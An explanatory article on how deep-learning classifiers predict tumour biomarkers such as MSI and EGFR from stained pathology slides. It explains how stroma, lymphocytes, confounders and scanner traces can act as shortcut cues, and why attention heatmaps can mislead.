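# Stroma and lymphocytes as shortcut cues in tumour biomarker classifiers

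## Slides, tissue types and how a classifier predicts a biomarker

A tumour biomarker is a measurable molecular property of a tumour, such as a mutation or a receptor protein, that guides treatment. Laboratories normally measure it with a chemical or genetic test. Since about 2018, researchers have also trained image classifiers to predict the test result from the stained slide that pathologists already use to diagnose the cancer. Some are accurate enough to interest hospitals, but it is less clear which features they use, because a slide also shows tissue other than tumour cells, such as connective tissue, blood vessels, immune cells and normal glands. A context cue is any visible feature outside the tumour cells that a classifier uses to predict the biomarker. Some context cues are consequences of the biomarker, while others merely accompanied it in the patients whose slides were used for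 training.

### The stained slide

The tissue comes from surgery to remove a tumour (a resection) or from a needle or endoscope that takes a small sample of the tumour (a biopsy). The laboratory fixes the tissue in formalin to stop decay, embeds it in paraffin wax and cuts the block into sections a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, thinner than most cells. Tissue that thin is almost transparent, so a technician adds two dyes. Haematoxylin binds mainly to the nucleic acids in cell nuclei and turns them blue or purple. Eosin binds to proteins and turns the cytoplasm and the fibres between cells pink. Laboratories use this pair of dyes, called H&E, on samples from nearly every solid tumour.

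A scanner then digitises the entire section as a whole-slide image. *Artificial Intelligence for Digital and Computational Pathology* (Song, Jaume and colleagues, 2024) describes the file as a pyramid of images showing the same tissue at several magnifications, typically from ×40 (about 0.25 micrometres per pixel) down to ×5 (about 2 micrometres per pixel). The largest image can reach 100,000 by 100,000 pixels, which at 0.25 micrometres per pixel covers a square of tissue 25 millimetres across.

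Tumour cells in a carcinoma, a cancer of lining or glandular tissue, usually lie in clumps, sheets or misshapen glands. Their nuclei tend to be large and uneven in size and outline. Stroma is the connective tissue, vessels and supporting cells around and between the tumour cells. It looks mostly pink because much of it is collagen, and it has thin, spindle-shaped nuclei scattered along the fibres. Lymphocytes are immune cells with small, round, very dark nuclei and very little cytoplasm, so a dense cluster looks like blue-black stippling even at low magnification. Lymphocytes that have moved into the tumour or its stroma are called tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes.

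H&E staining does not show mutations directly, so an image can reveal one only through its effects on the tumour cells, those cells' effects on the surrounding tissue, or something else that tends to occur in the same patients.

### What the molecular test measures, and why hospitals want a substitute

The standard tests measure the molecules directly. Immunohistochemistry uses an antibody that binds to one protein and leaves a coloured deposit there. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies a chosen stretch of DNA so that it can be checked for known changes, and next-generation sequencing reads many genes at once. One frequent target is microsatellite instability (MSI), a high mutation rate in short DNA repeats that results from failed mismatch repair, the cell's system for correcting copying errors. Patients whose tumours have MSI are more likely to respond to drugs that unblock the immune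 response to the cancer. In lung adenocarcinoma, the target is often a mutation in the gene *EGFR*, which can make patients eligible for a different class of drug.

All of this takes money, time and tissue. *Evaluating Cancer-Related Biomarkers Based on Pathological Images*, a 2021 review, reports that measuring tumour mutational burden, the overall number of mutations, usually costs more than a thousand dollars. For lung cancer, *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that sequencing results take two to three weeks from the biopsy, and cites estimates that 24–28% of cases in the United States never get an *EGFR* test. A PCR test is faster, but it misses some of the less common mutations and uses up tissue. Lung biopsies are tiny, and up to a quarter of cases have too little tissue left to sequence after the rapid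 tests.

The H&E slide, by contrast, already exists, and analysing its scan consumes no tissue. Campanella and colleagues built a classifier called EAGLE for this setting, using 8,461 slides from several institutions. They propose using it as a filter before the rapid test. A very low score counts as negative and a very high score as positive, and only samples with scores in between get the rapid test. Positives still go on to sequencing. In a simulation on 374 samples from primary tumours, the loosest thresholds they considered would have avoided 43% of the rapid tests. Of the samples called negative, 95.2% were truly negative, compared with 95.4% for the rapid test alone. This use is modest and realistic, but a sample misclassified at either extreme skips the rapid test, which might have caught the error.

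### From slide to score

*From Whole-slide Image to Biomarker Prediction* (El Nahhas, van Treeck and colleagues, 2023) describes a workflow that is convenient to follow because each step is documented for other hospitals to copy. Newer systems mostly use the same steps with better components. The example here is a single slide from a colorectal cancer whose MSI status the classifier has to predict.

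The image is too large for a network to process whole, so the software cuts it into tiles of 224 by 224 pixels and discards those that are blurred or mostly empty glass. At the default resolution of 1.14 micrometres per pixel, each tile is about 255 micrometres wide. A lymphocyte is under 10 micrometres wide, so a tile can hold hundreds of cells of several kinds. Higher magnification shows nuclei more sharply but fits less of the surrounding tissue into each tile. Song and colleagues write that predicting mutations usually requires ×20 magnification or higher, while El Nahhas and colleagues chose roughly ×10 based on performance and computing requirements.

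Next, a pathology foundation model turns each tile into a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises its appearance. The model is a large network pretrained on many slides without biomarker labels, using tasks whose answers come from the images themselves, such as predicting a hidden part of an image from the rest. The encoder in the 2023 workflow learned from 14 million tiles and produces 768 numbers per tile. Its successors trained on far more tiles. *DS@GT ARC at MEDIQA-CORE-Task-1 2026* (2026) gives about 1.3 billion tiles from 171,000 slides for Prov-GigaPath, and more than 100 million tiles from over 100,000 slides for UNI. The compact encoder in *GigaPath-Flash and GigaTIME-Flash* (2026) reduces the 150,528 colour values in a tile's pixels to 384 numbers. Developers commonly leave the encoder unchanged when they train the biomarker classifier, because thousands of tiles and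 the whole network do not fit together in a graphics card's memory. For EAGLE, however, Campanella and colleagues did adjust the foundation model to the *EGFR* task.

The slide is now a table with one row per tile, and the classifier has to get from there to a single answer. The usual method is multiple instance learning (MIL): training on one label per slide while the model decides how to combine the slide's tiles. The most popular way to combine them comes from Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*. Write h₁, …, h_K for the feature vectors of the K tiles. The slide vector z is a weighted average of them:

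z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + a_K h_K, with every a_k ≥ 0 and a₁ + a₂ + … + a_K = 1.

The attention weight a_k is the share that tile k receives in the average. A small network computes a raw value for each tile from that tile's own vector h_k, e_k = wᵀ tanh(V h_k), where the vector w and the matrix V are learned in training. The weights are then a_k = exp(e_k) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(e_K)), so they are positive and sum to one for any number of tiles.

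In the simplest version, a linear output layer multiplies each entry of z by a learned coefficient, then sums the results and adds a constant to give a score, s = u·z + b. A logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts s into a probability between 0 and 1.

As a toy example, suppose a slide has three tiles, each described by a vector with two entries. A tile of tumour has the vector (2, 0), a tile of stroma packed with lymphocytes has (0, 3), and a tile of muscle has (0, 0). Let the attention weights be 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the output coefficients (0.5, 1) and the constant −1. Then z = (0.6, 1.8), the score is 0.3 + 1.8 − 1 = 1.1, and the predicted probability of MSI is about 0.75. Because the score is linear once the attention weights are set, it is the sum of the tiles' contributions and the constant. The tumour contributed 0.3 and the stroma 1.8.

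In some current systems, the vectors of different tiles influence one another before any final averaging. El Nahhas and colleagues use a transformer to combine the tiles, and the slide encoder in GigaPath-Flash works on a related principle. The vector for a tumour tile may therefore already contain information from stroma on the other side of the slide when the model pools the vectors.

### One label for the whole slide

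Training adjusts w, V, u and b to move the predicted probabilities towards the known labels. If the toy slide's tumour does have MSI, the penalty is −ln 0.75, or about 0.29. The penalty depends only on the score and the label, so a second model that reached the same score of 1.1 entirely from the tumour tile would have the same penalty on this slide, and training would not favour it. The formula also doesn't mark tiles as tumour or stroma. If stroma separates the positive slides from the negative ones more easily than tumour cells do, training will shift weight to the stroma.

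The labels don't include locations because of how the tests work. Sequencing and PCR start by extracting DNA from a piece of tissue, which destroys any record of where in the piece it came from. Couture (2022), in *Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Molecular Tumor Biomarkers from H&E*, notes that pathologists typically cannot tell which regions of a tumour go with a mutation, so they cannot add the missing locations by hand. Immunohistochemistry is the main exception, because it leaves a deposit where the protein is. There are also far fewer labels than tiles. El Nahhas and colleagues trained their MSI model on 444 patients, each with one yes-or-no label, while a single slide can yield thousands of tiles.

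Classical MIL has a rule that would help, which is that each tile has a hidden label and a slide is positive exactly when at least one tile is. Ilse and colleagues tested their method on problems where this rule holds by construction. In one, a set of handwritten digits was positive if it contained a 9. In another, an image of colon tissue was positive if it contained any nucleus from the epithelium, the layer in which colon cancer starts. The attention weights picked out the nines in the example they show and substantially matched the marked epithelial nuclei. But in those problems, something visible in particular tiles defined the label. With MSI or an *EGFR* mutation, the hidden label of a stroma tile should be negative, because stroma does not carry the tumour's mutation, but attention pooling does not enforce that. It averages vectors, and a vector from stroma can push the average towards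 "positive" as well as any other.

Couture reports that most studies exclude non-tumour tissue before training, often with a separate network that detects tumour. El Nahhas and colleagues keep it, arguing that a classifier with enough examples learns to separate relevant tiles from irrelevant ones. This is reasonable for tissue unrelated to the label, such as a strip of normal muscle that turns up equally often in both groups. But it fails for stroma or lymphocytes that correlate with the label, because training treats whatever helps predict the label as relevant. Excluding non-tumour tiles removes tissue far from the tumour cells but leaves much of the stroma and lymphocytes near them. A tile 255 micrometres across in the middle of a tumour will often include some of both, and a tumour detector keeps it.

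### Measuring accuracy: AUROC

Studies in this field mostly report accuracy as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, abbreviated AUROC or AUC. It equals the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model gives scores of 0.9 and 0.6 to two tumours with MSI, and 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 to three without it. The 0.9 is higher than all three negative scores, and the 0.6 is higher than all but the 0.7. Five of the six positive-negative pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A tie would count as half a correct pair. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

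The MSI model of El Nahhas and colleagues reached 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.94) on 105 patients from a collection it had not trained on. EAGLE reached 0.89 in a silent trial, in which Campanella and colleagues ran it on new patients as they arrived without letting the output affect their care.

A model's AUROC can change a lot depending on which patients it is tested on. In the same hospital's validation slides, EAGLE scored 0.90 on primary tumours and 0.75 on metastases. *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction* later reported a test of EAGLE and another model, DeepGEM, on 1,759 patients from a different cancer centre. The two models had scored 0.89 and 0.88 on a public dataset. On the new patients, EAGLE scored 0.83 and DeepGEM 0.68.

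AUROC also does not depend on how a model arrives at its ranking. If MSI tumours in a dataset nearly always have dense lymphocytes, a model that only estimates lymphocyte density will rank the patients well, and its AUROC could match that of a model that uses the tumour nuclei.

### How prediction from routine slides began

The idea that surrounding tissue indicates a biomarker predates deep networks. Pathologists had linked MSI in colorectal cancer to tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes and other visible traits, and Couture describes models that predicted MSI from such traits with limited accuracy. The first machine-learning attempts on H&E images used general-purpose image descriptors and had little success.

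Deep learning quickly changed the results. Campanella and colleagues credit Coudray and co-workers, who published in 2018, with the seminal work on *EGFR* in lung cancer. The 2018 model had an AUROC of 0.826, but the test set was so small that the confidence interval ran from 0.628 to 0.979, and someone had to outline the tumour by hand first. In 2019 Kather and co-workers predicted MSI in several gastrointestinal cancers from tiles of tumour regions. Jang, Yim and Lee (2026) treat that work as the foundation for later MSI studies in *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*. Also in 2019, *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms to Assess Hormonal Status From Tissue Microarrays* applied the approach to breast cancer, and by 2020 Echle and co-workers had assembled data from 8,836 patients for an MSI model.

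Many of those early systems gave every tile the patient's label and averaged the tile predictions, and their encoders were often pretrained on everyday photographs. Attention-based MIL and then pathology foundation models have since replaced these methods. Some recent encoders are designed specifically for biomarkers, such as the one in *Towards Cellular-Scale Interpretability in Pathology Foundation Models for Biomarker Assessment* (2025), which was pretrained on more than 80,000 slides. Classifiers are still trained on patient-level labels, however. Jang and colleagues found 110 studies of biomarker prediction in digestive-tract and liver cancers alone, 42 of them on MSI, but judged the evidence limited by uneven methods and too little validation.

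### Shortcuts and confounders

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't specific to it, so the link can fail in other data. *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'*, in The ASCO Post, compares using one to judging a restaurant by the queue outside. The queue is informative because people do line up for good food, but they also line up for cheap drinks or because the place next door has closed.

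A confounder is a variable that is associated with both the biomarker and the image, and that creates or inflates the apparent link between them. In the restaurant example, suppose someone learned the queue rule in a theatre district, where high rents drive out bad kitchens and theatre crowds create queues everywhere. Good food and long queues would then go together even if no diner could tell good food from bad. The district is the confounder and the queue is the shortcut. The rule would stop working in a quiet suburb, which has neither the high rents nor the theatre crowds.

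In a tumour dataset, the confounder might be the tumour's grade, its position in the bowel, or a second mutation that often occurs with the one being predicted. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues found strong dependencies between biomarkers and other clinical and tissue features across several cancer types and datasets. They conclude that models trained on such data learn confounded signals. The shortcut cue can be a stain artefact or a cell type that often occurs with the label; *Artificial Intelligence Models for the Detection of Microsatellite Instability from Whole-Slide Imaging* names both as sources of bias.

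A shortcut can arise without a confounder. Lymphocytes may gather in a tumour because of its MSI, but they may also gather in other tumours for unrelated reasons, so they can be a real effect of the biomarker without being specific to it. A classifier trained on slide labels learns the association regardless of its cause. El Nahhas and colleagues call their method "associative modeling" and disclaim any causal interpretation.

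## When surrounding tissue is a real sign of a biomarker and when it is a confounder

Why lymphocytes or stroma occur with a biomarker makes no difference in training, but it matters when a hospital uses the classifier on its own patients, because some of these associations hold almost everywhere and others hold only where the training slides came from. Causal diagrams show the possible reasons compactly. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* (Boge and Mosig, 2024) explains them with the old dispute over smoking. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from a supposed cause to its effect. In this example, one arrow runs from smoking to tar deposits in the lung, and another from tar deposits to cancer. An arrow from A to B means that changing A while leaving everything else alone would change B.

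Between a context cue and a biomarker label, four arrangements of arrows are worth separating.

| Relation | Arrows, in words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The cue is part of the label | The cue goes into the formula that produces the label | Immune cells in some PD-L1 scores |
| The cue is an effect of the biomarker | The biomarker leads to the cue | Lymphocytes in tumours with MSI |
| The cue reflects a correlated trait | A third trait leads to the cue and tends to occur with the biomarker; no arrow joins cue and biomarker | Tissue changes that go with tumour grade or with a second mutation |
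| The cue comes from slide production | The hospital's equipment leads to the cue, and the hospital's patients determine how common the biomarker is | Traces of a stain or scanner |

If every lymphocyte were removed from a tumour and nothing else changed, a PD-L1 score that includes immune cells would fall, and the label might flip from positive to negative. An MSI label would stay the same, because the tumour's mismatch repair would still be broken. If the repair had never failed, fewer lymphocytes would have arrived, but the slide would have the same tint from the staining machine. Nobody can run these experiments on a patient, so researchers have to infer each causal link from indirect measurements.

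### Immune cells in the PD-L1 score

PD-L1 is a protein that tumour cells and some immune cells carry on their surface. Its level helps doctors decide who should receive drugs that unblock the immune response. Pathologists stain for it with an antibody and then turn the staining into a number, but the formula varies. In lung cancer they use the tumour proportion score, which Jiao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *A weakly supervised deep learning framework for automated PD-L1 expression analysis*, give as

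tumour proportion score = 100 × (PD-L1-positive tumour cells) / (all viable tumour cells),

with cut-offs at 1% and 50%. For breast cancer, Cheng, Lama and colleagues (2025), in *Synergistic H&E and IHC image analysis by AI predicts cancer biomarkers*, use the combined positive score,

combined positive score = 100 × (PD-L1-positive tumour cells, lymphocytes and macrophages) / (all viable tumour cells),

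and call a tumour positive at 10 or above. Macrophages are another type of immune cell. Both groups used the same antibody kit, so one stained slide can receive two quite different scores purely because of the counting rule.

An invented slide has 1,000 viable tumour cells, 40 of which carry PD-L1, and 80 PD-L1-positive immune cells. Its tumour proportion score is 4 and its combined positive score is 12, which is positive under the breast cancer rule. Without the immune cells, both scores would be 4, and the slide would be negative under that rule. The lymphocytes are therefore direct evidence for the combined score but at best indirect evidence for the tumour proportion score, which they help predict only if tumours with many lymphocytes also tend to have more PD-L1 on their own cells. Even for the combined score, the evidence is incomplete, because an H&E slide shows lymphocytes but not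 whether they carry PD-L1.

Jiao and colleagues built a system that estimates the tumour proportion score, which counts only tumour cells, from PD-L1-stained slides. A separate network first discards patches without tumour so that the main model does not learn from irrelevant tissue. This filter classified about 92% of some 19,000 test patches correctly. For a combined score, which also counts some immune cells, the same filter might discard cells that should be counted.

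The strength of the indirect link will depend on the cancer. In colorectal cancer it looks weak. Haruki, Kosumi and colleagues (2020), in *An integrated analysis of lymphocytic reaction, tumour molecular characteristics and patient survival*, had PD-L1 staining results for 681 tumours. The two highest staining grades occurred in 36% of the tumours with few or no lymphocytes on the cancer cells, and in 25% of the others. Their grading scale is not the tumour proportion score, but these results give no reason to expect that a classifier could infer PD-L1 status from lymphocytes in colorectal cancer.

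### How failed repair brings lymphocytes into the tumour

The relation is different for MSI, because the test looks only at DNA and immune cells aren't part of the result. Yoon and Sinicrope (2018) describe the biological link between MSI and lymphocytes in *Heterogeneity in the lymphocytic infiltration of deficient DNA mismatch repair colon cancers*. A tumour loses mismatch repair, usually because it has silenced the repair gene *MLH1* or because the patient inherited a faulty repair gene. Copying errors then accumulate in short DNA repeats, some of which lie inside genes. A cell reads a gene three letters at a time, so gaining or losing a single letter shifts every triplet after it and garbles the rest of the protein. This is called a frameshift mutation. Fragments of the garbled protein are neoantigens, peptides that the immune system can recognise as foreign, and lymphocytes enter the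 tumour in response.

In *Multilevel genomics of colorectal cancers with microsatellite instability*, MSI tumours had a median of 1,169 predicted neoantigens, with a range of 376 to 4,245. Frameshift mutations produced an average of 1.3 predicted neoantigens each, compared with 0.5 for single-letter substitutions.

Pathologists see more lymphocytes in tumours with MSI, as expected if the mechanism is right. The largest count here comes from Haruki and colleagues, who used 1,465 colorectal cancers from two long-running American cohorts. One pathologist, who did not know the other results, graded several lymphocyte patterns on the H&E sections from 0 to 3+. One pattern was lymphocytes lying directly on the cancer cells, which is narrower than the usual sense of tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes. Of the 1,057 tumours that also had an MSI result, this pattern was present at grade 1+ or higher in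 124 of the 176 with MSI (70%) and in 152 of the 881 without it (17%).

*Tumor-infiltrating lymphocytes are a marker for microsatellite instability in colorectal carcinoma* (2001) tested whether lymphocyte counts in 138 tumours could determine who needs an MSI test. A threshold of five lymphocytes per ten microscope fields caught 93% of the tumours with MSI and correctly ruled out 62% of the rest. *Tumor infiltrating lymphocytes*, a study of 215 colorectal cancers, used antibody stains for T cells (the lymphocytes that recognise neoantigens) and found the same association with MSI in every part of the tumour examined. In a regression that also included grade, stage, age, sex and position in the bowel, MSI raised the odds of activated T cells among the cancer cells about 5.5-fold. Stage also had an effect, but grade and position had no major influence. Only 27 of the tumours had MSI, so a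 modest effect of grade could easily have been missed, but the result does favour a direct effect of MSI on lymphocytes over one that acts through grade.

None of these comparisons establishes that the garbled proteins attract the lymphocytes. Better evidence comes from the tumour's mutations. If T cells kill the cells that display the most recognisable fragments of these proteins, surviving tumours should contain fewer of the mutations that produce those fragments. *The shared frameshift mutation landscape of microsatellite-unstable cancers suggests immunoediting* reports this pattern in colorectal and endometrial cancers with MSI, where mutations were rarer the more immunogenic their predicted fragments were. The pattern was absent in tumours with a mutated *beta-2-microglobulin* gene. That gene encodes part of the molecule on which cells display fragments to T cells, so once it is broken,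 recognisable mutations do little to expose a cell to attack.

In *Genomic Correlates of Immune-Cell Infiltrates in Colorectal Carcinoma*, Giannakis, Mu and colleagues (2016) sequenced the protein-coding genes of 619 colorectal tumours. They found that mutations in the genes for the display molecules were more common in tumours with more lymphocytes on the cancer cells, and interpreted this as selection for cells that can hide from lymphocytes. Their patients came from the same two cohorts as those of Haruki and colleagues, so the result is not fully independent confirmation.

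*Multilevel genomics* used gene activity to estimate immune infiltration and found more of it in 73 tumours with MSI than in 160 without. But within the MSI group, tumours with more mutations were not more infiltrated, which fits less well with the idea that neoantigens drive infiltration. The response may saturate, since even the tumour with the fewest predicted neoantigens had 376, or something besides the number of neoantigens may set the level of infiltration once MSI is present. Either way, lymphocytes are an unreliable cue for MSI in individual patients. Of the 176 MSI tumours graded by Haruki and colleagues, 52 had few or no lymphocytes on the cancer cells, and a classifier that depended on lymphocytes would miss most of those 52 patients.

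### Inflamed tumours without MSI

A larger problem is that only 45% of the tumours in this collection with lymphocytes on the cancer cells had MSI. Just 17% of the tumours without MSI had these lymphocytes, but because MSI is uncommon, those 152 tumours outnumbered the 124 that had both lymphocytes and MSI.

This is partly because MSI is only one way to acquire neoantigens. Giannakis and colleagues compared predicted neoantigens with lymphocyte grades in 525 tumours and found a rank correlation of 0.36 for lymphocytes on the cancer cells, where 1 is a perfect match. Neoantigens and lymphocytes were still correlated after the researchers excluded tumours with MSI and those with mutations in *POLE*, a gene whose failure also produces very many mutations. Altered proteins therefore also attract lymphocytes in tumours without these defects, though less strongly.

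Some lymphocytes in these tumours may not be responding to the cancer. Lizarralde-Guerrero, Zucaro and colleagues (2024), in *Single-cell analysis of T lymphocytes infiltrating colorectal carcinoma*, discuss work that sequenced the receptors of individual T cells. The T cells tended to be specific to the tumour in cases with MSI, but had the features of bystanders in cases without it. This is a clear biological difference, but it lies in the receptor, which H&E does not stain, so a classifier would need some other visible trace of it, such as where the cells sit.

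The position of lymphocytes carries some information about MSI. Haruki and colleagues also graded lymphocytes in the stroma between the tumour glands. At the lowest threshold, these were present in 93% of the tumours with MSI and 84% of the others. If the three published categories (low, intermediate and high) are used as a crude score for MSI, the counts give an AUROC of 0.78 for lymphocytes on the cancer cells and 0.66 for lymphocytes in the stroma. A classifier that only counted the small dark nuclei in a tile would not distinguish the two groups, and would lose some of the stronger signal from lymphocytes on the cancer cells.

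### A classifier that uses only lymphocytes

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 colorectal tumours, of which 150 have MSI. Of the tumours with MSI, 70% are lymphocyte-rich, and so are 15% of the other 850. These round numbers are invented but close to the real ones. Suppose also that a classifier ignores the tumour cells and gives every lymphocyte-rich tumour a high score and every other tumour a low one.

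It calls 105 of the MSI tumours positive, along with about 128 of the others, so 45% of its positive calls are right. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen tumour with MSI scores higher than one without, counting ties as half. The tumour with MSI is lymphocyte-rich and the other is not in 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.595 of pairs, and these are ordered correctly. The two tumours get the same score in 0.70 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.36 of pairs. The AUROC is therefore 0.595 + 0.36/2 = 0.775.

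A second hospital also has 150 tumours with MSI out of 1,000, and again 70% of them are lymphocyte-rich. But its other tumours are more inflamed, and 35% of them are lymphocyte-rich. The classifier still produces 105 true positives, but now also produces about 298 false positives.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| MSI tumours that are lymphocyte-rich | 70% | 70% |
| Other tumours that are lymphocyte-rich | 15% | 35% |
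| False positive calls | about 128 | about 298 |
| Positive calls that are right | 45% | 26% |
| AUROC | 0.775 | 0.675 |

Failed repair attracts lymphocytes in the same way in both hospitals. Only the case mix differs, meaning the proportions of tumour types, grades and patient groups that each hospital sees. Such differences are plausible. In the data of Haruki and colleagues, lymphocytes lay on the cancer cells in 32% of stage II tumours but in 15% of stage IV tumours, which have spread to distant organs. These percentages include tumours with MSI, so they overstate how much tumours without MSI would vary.

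A drop in AUROC is at least a visible warning. If the two hospitals differed only in how common MSI is, the AUROC would stay the same, but positive calls would be less reliable at the hospital where MSI is rarer. In the 2001 study, for example, tumours with MSI were deliberately collected and made up 49% of the series. At that rate, about 70% of tumours above the study's lymphocyte threshold would have MSI. The study also considers a population in which 12% of tumours have MSI. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the figure falls to about 25%.

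The lymphocyte rule may still be useful for choosing which tumours to send for a molecular test, as the 2001 study proposed. At 12%, it would have cut the number of tests by more than half while finding 93% of the cases. When the rule is used this way, a false positive leads only to an unneeded test. False positives are much more harmful if a hospital treats the classifier's output as the MSI result and chooses drugs based on it.

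### When the cue belongs to another trait

MSI increases the number of lymphocytes in a tumour, but another biomarker can be statistically linked to lymphocytes without affecting them. Haruki and colleagues found lymphocytes on the cancer cells in 54% of tumours with a mutation in the gene *BRAF* and in 21% of tumours without one. *BRAF* mutations and MSI are codependent in colorectal cancer, meaning that they occur together more often than chance would predict, so this difference could arise even if *BRAF* had no influence on the immune system. A classifier trained to predict *BRAF* mutations could score well by detecting lymphocytes, but it would then tend to fail on patients who have only one of the two alterations.

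The same cue can therefore have different causal relations to different labels. Lymphocytes are part of the label when it is a combined PD-L1 score and an effect of the biomarker when it is MSI, but they may be neither when it is *BRAF*.

Tumour grade raises the same issue less clearly. Grade describes how far a tumour has lost the structure of normal tissue, and poorly differentiated tumours have lost most of it. Lymphocytes lay on the cancer cells in 56% of the poorly differentiated tumours of Haruki and colleagues and in 22% of the rest. (A sentence in their results states the opposite, but their counts are clear.) Tumours on the right side of the bowel had these lymphocytes more often than rectal tumours, 36% against 13%. MSI tumours are themselves more often poorly differentiated and on the right side, as the 215-tumour study confirmed, so these percentages fit several causal explanations.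 MSI might lead to both high grade and lymphocytes, without either affecting the other. High grade might attract some lymphocytes independently of MSI. Or the position in the bowel might influence both MSI and the immune response, which would make it a confounder in the strict sense.

The diagrams predict different lymphocyte levels in tumours without MSI. If grade is linked to lymphocytes only because MSI tumours tend to be high-grade, poorly differentiated tumours without MSI should have no more lymphocytes than other tumours without MSI. If grade itself affects lymphocyte levels, they should have more, and a hospital that sees many high-grade tumours will get more false positives. The regression on 215 tumours favours the first possibility, but the sample is small.

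### Stroma

There is less evidence for stroma, and much of it comes from the classifiers themselves. Boge and Mosig discuss a colorectal classifier that Niehues and co-workers published in 2023. The developers used heatmaps, which colour each part of an image by a computed value, to see which tissue went with each prediction. The highlighted areas were well differentiated and rich in stroma in tumours without MSI, while in tumours with MSI they tended to contain poorly differentiated glands and stroma full of immune cells. Boge and Mosig note that this agrees with what pathologists had already reported about the two subtypes.

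MSI plausibly causes lymphocytes to infiltrate the stroma, since this is the same immune response seen a little further from the cancer cells. But infiltrated stroma is no more specific to MSI. Haruki and colleagues gave the two highest grades for lymphocytes in the stroma to 64 of the 176 tumours with MSI (36%) and to 75 of the 881 without it (9%), so more than half of the tumours with heavily infiltrated stroma did not have MSI.

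It is harder to tell whether plain, collagen-rich stroma is a real sign of intact mismatch repair or a confounder. Intact mismatch repair is the normal state of a cell, and it is not obvious why it would produce more connective tissue. The stroma appeared together with good differentiation, and tumours without MSI are more often well differentiated, so the classifier may have used stroma as a stand-in for grade. If so, it would tend to misclassify poorly differentiated tumours without MSI and well-differentiated tumours with it. Stroma-rich areas may also simply be typical of most of these tumours, and the model may assign them to the common class because nothing in them suggests the rare one.

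Boge and Mosig's main argument is that such an account should count as an explanation only if someone can test it on the tissue. Targeted stains or measurements on small excised areas could show whether the highlighted stroma contains the expected immune cells. They found that studies in this field often offered explanations that could be tested this way but did not test them.

### Traces of slide production

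The last relation can arise without any biological link. A hospital's fixation, staining and scanner leave traces in its slides, called a site signature, that a model can detect. If one hospital contributes most of the positive cases to a training set, its signature predicts the label. Neither the signature nor the biomarker causes the other, but both are associated with the hospital the patient went to.

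Boge and Mosig use an example from chest X-rays. Zech and co-workers showed in 2018 that a system for detecting pneumonia, trained on images from several centres, had learned to recognise X-rays taken on an emergency room's device. Pneumonia was much more common among patients X-rayed there, so recognising the device improved the system's accuracy on that data. At a clinic with different equipment, the system would not have this clue.

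The signature left by a hospital's staining and scanner can look like a context cue in a tissue slide. A hospital that uses more eosin will have pinker stroma, so a model that uses the shade could appear to be using the stroma. Unlike mismatch repair, the staining and the scanner can be changed by a researcher. Scanning the same slide on a second machine changes the signature but not the patient's biomarker, so if the prediction changes, the scanner must have contributed to it.

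## How heatmaps are computed and what their values mean

Surrounding tissue can mislead a classifier only if the classifier uses it, which developers usually check with a heatmap. Heatmaps from different methods look similar, but their colours represent different quantities. Depending on the method, a bright patch of lymphocytes can mean that those tiles had a large weight in the average, that they raised the score, or that the score would be high if the slide contained only those tiles.

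### Attention maps

An attention map takes almost no extra computation because the classifier has already given every tile an attention weight. The software just colours each tile's position by its weight. This is partly why attention maps are the most common kind of heatmap in the field (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, 2026).

The weights on a slide sum to one, so on a slide with 10,000 tiles the average weight is only 0.0001. To make such small numbers visible, developers often rescale them within each slide. *DTFD-MIL* (2022) gives the usual formula:

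a′_k = (a_k − a_min) / (a_max − a_min).

The tile with the largest weight gets the value 1 and the tile with the smallest gets 0. Every slide therefore has at least one tile in the brightest colour, even if its weights are nearly equal, and the same colour on two slides can stand for very different weights. In a comparison on lymph node slides, *DTFD-MIL* reports that the attention maps always had strongly highlighted regions in slides without cancer.

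### Why attention has no sign

Attention weights are always positive, so a weight determines how much a tile counts but not in which direction. With a linear output layer, the direction comes from the tile's own score, t_k = u·h_k, and the slide score s = u·z + b is the sum

s = a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ + … + a_K t_K + b.

Each tile contributes its attention weight times its score. In an invented example, a slide has three tiles, the classifier predicts MSI, and the constant b is zero.

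| Tile | Attention weight | Rescaled weight | Tile score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 0.2 | 0.17 | +2.0 | +0.40 |
| Lymphocytes | 0.7 | 1.00 | −0.5 | −0.35 |
| Stroma | 0.1 | 0.00 | +0.1 | +0.01 |

The contributions add up to +0.06, which gives a predicted probability of about 0.515. The lymphocyte tile is by far the brightest on the attention map. A pathologist who knows that MSI tumours attract lymphocytes would probably find this map reassuring, even though the classifier counted the lymphocyte tile as evidence against MSI.

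The same thing happens in simpler tasks. Bonnaffé, Hamdy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Beyond attention* that when a model has to distinguish benign from cancerous prostate tissue, its attention map will highlight both, because both help the model classify.

A tile's contribution also differs from the effect of removing the tile. Without the lymphocyte tile, the other two weights rise to 0.67 and 0.33 so that they still sum to one. The score becomes 1.37, whereas subtracting the tile's contribution of −0.35 from the original score would give 0.41.

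### Tile scores, alone and combined with attention

One way to show direction is to colour each tile by its own predicted probability. The method known as "single" does this by running the classifier on one tile at a time, as if that tile were the whole slide. The tile's attention weight is then 1, and the output depends only on t_k + b. In the example, the tumour tile gets a probability of 0.88, the lymphocyte tile 0.38 and the stroma tile 0.52. Bright regions on the map are made up of tiles that the classifier would call positive if each were its only input.

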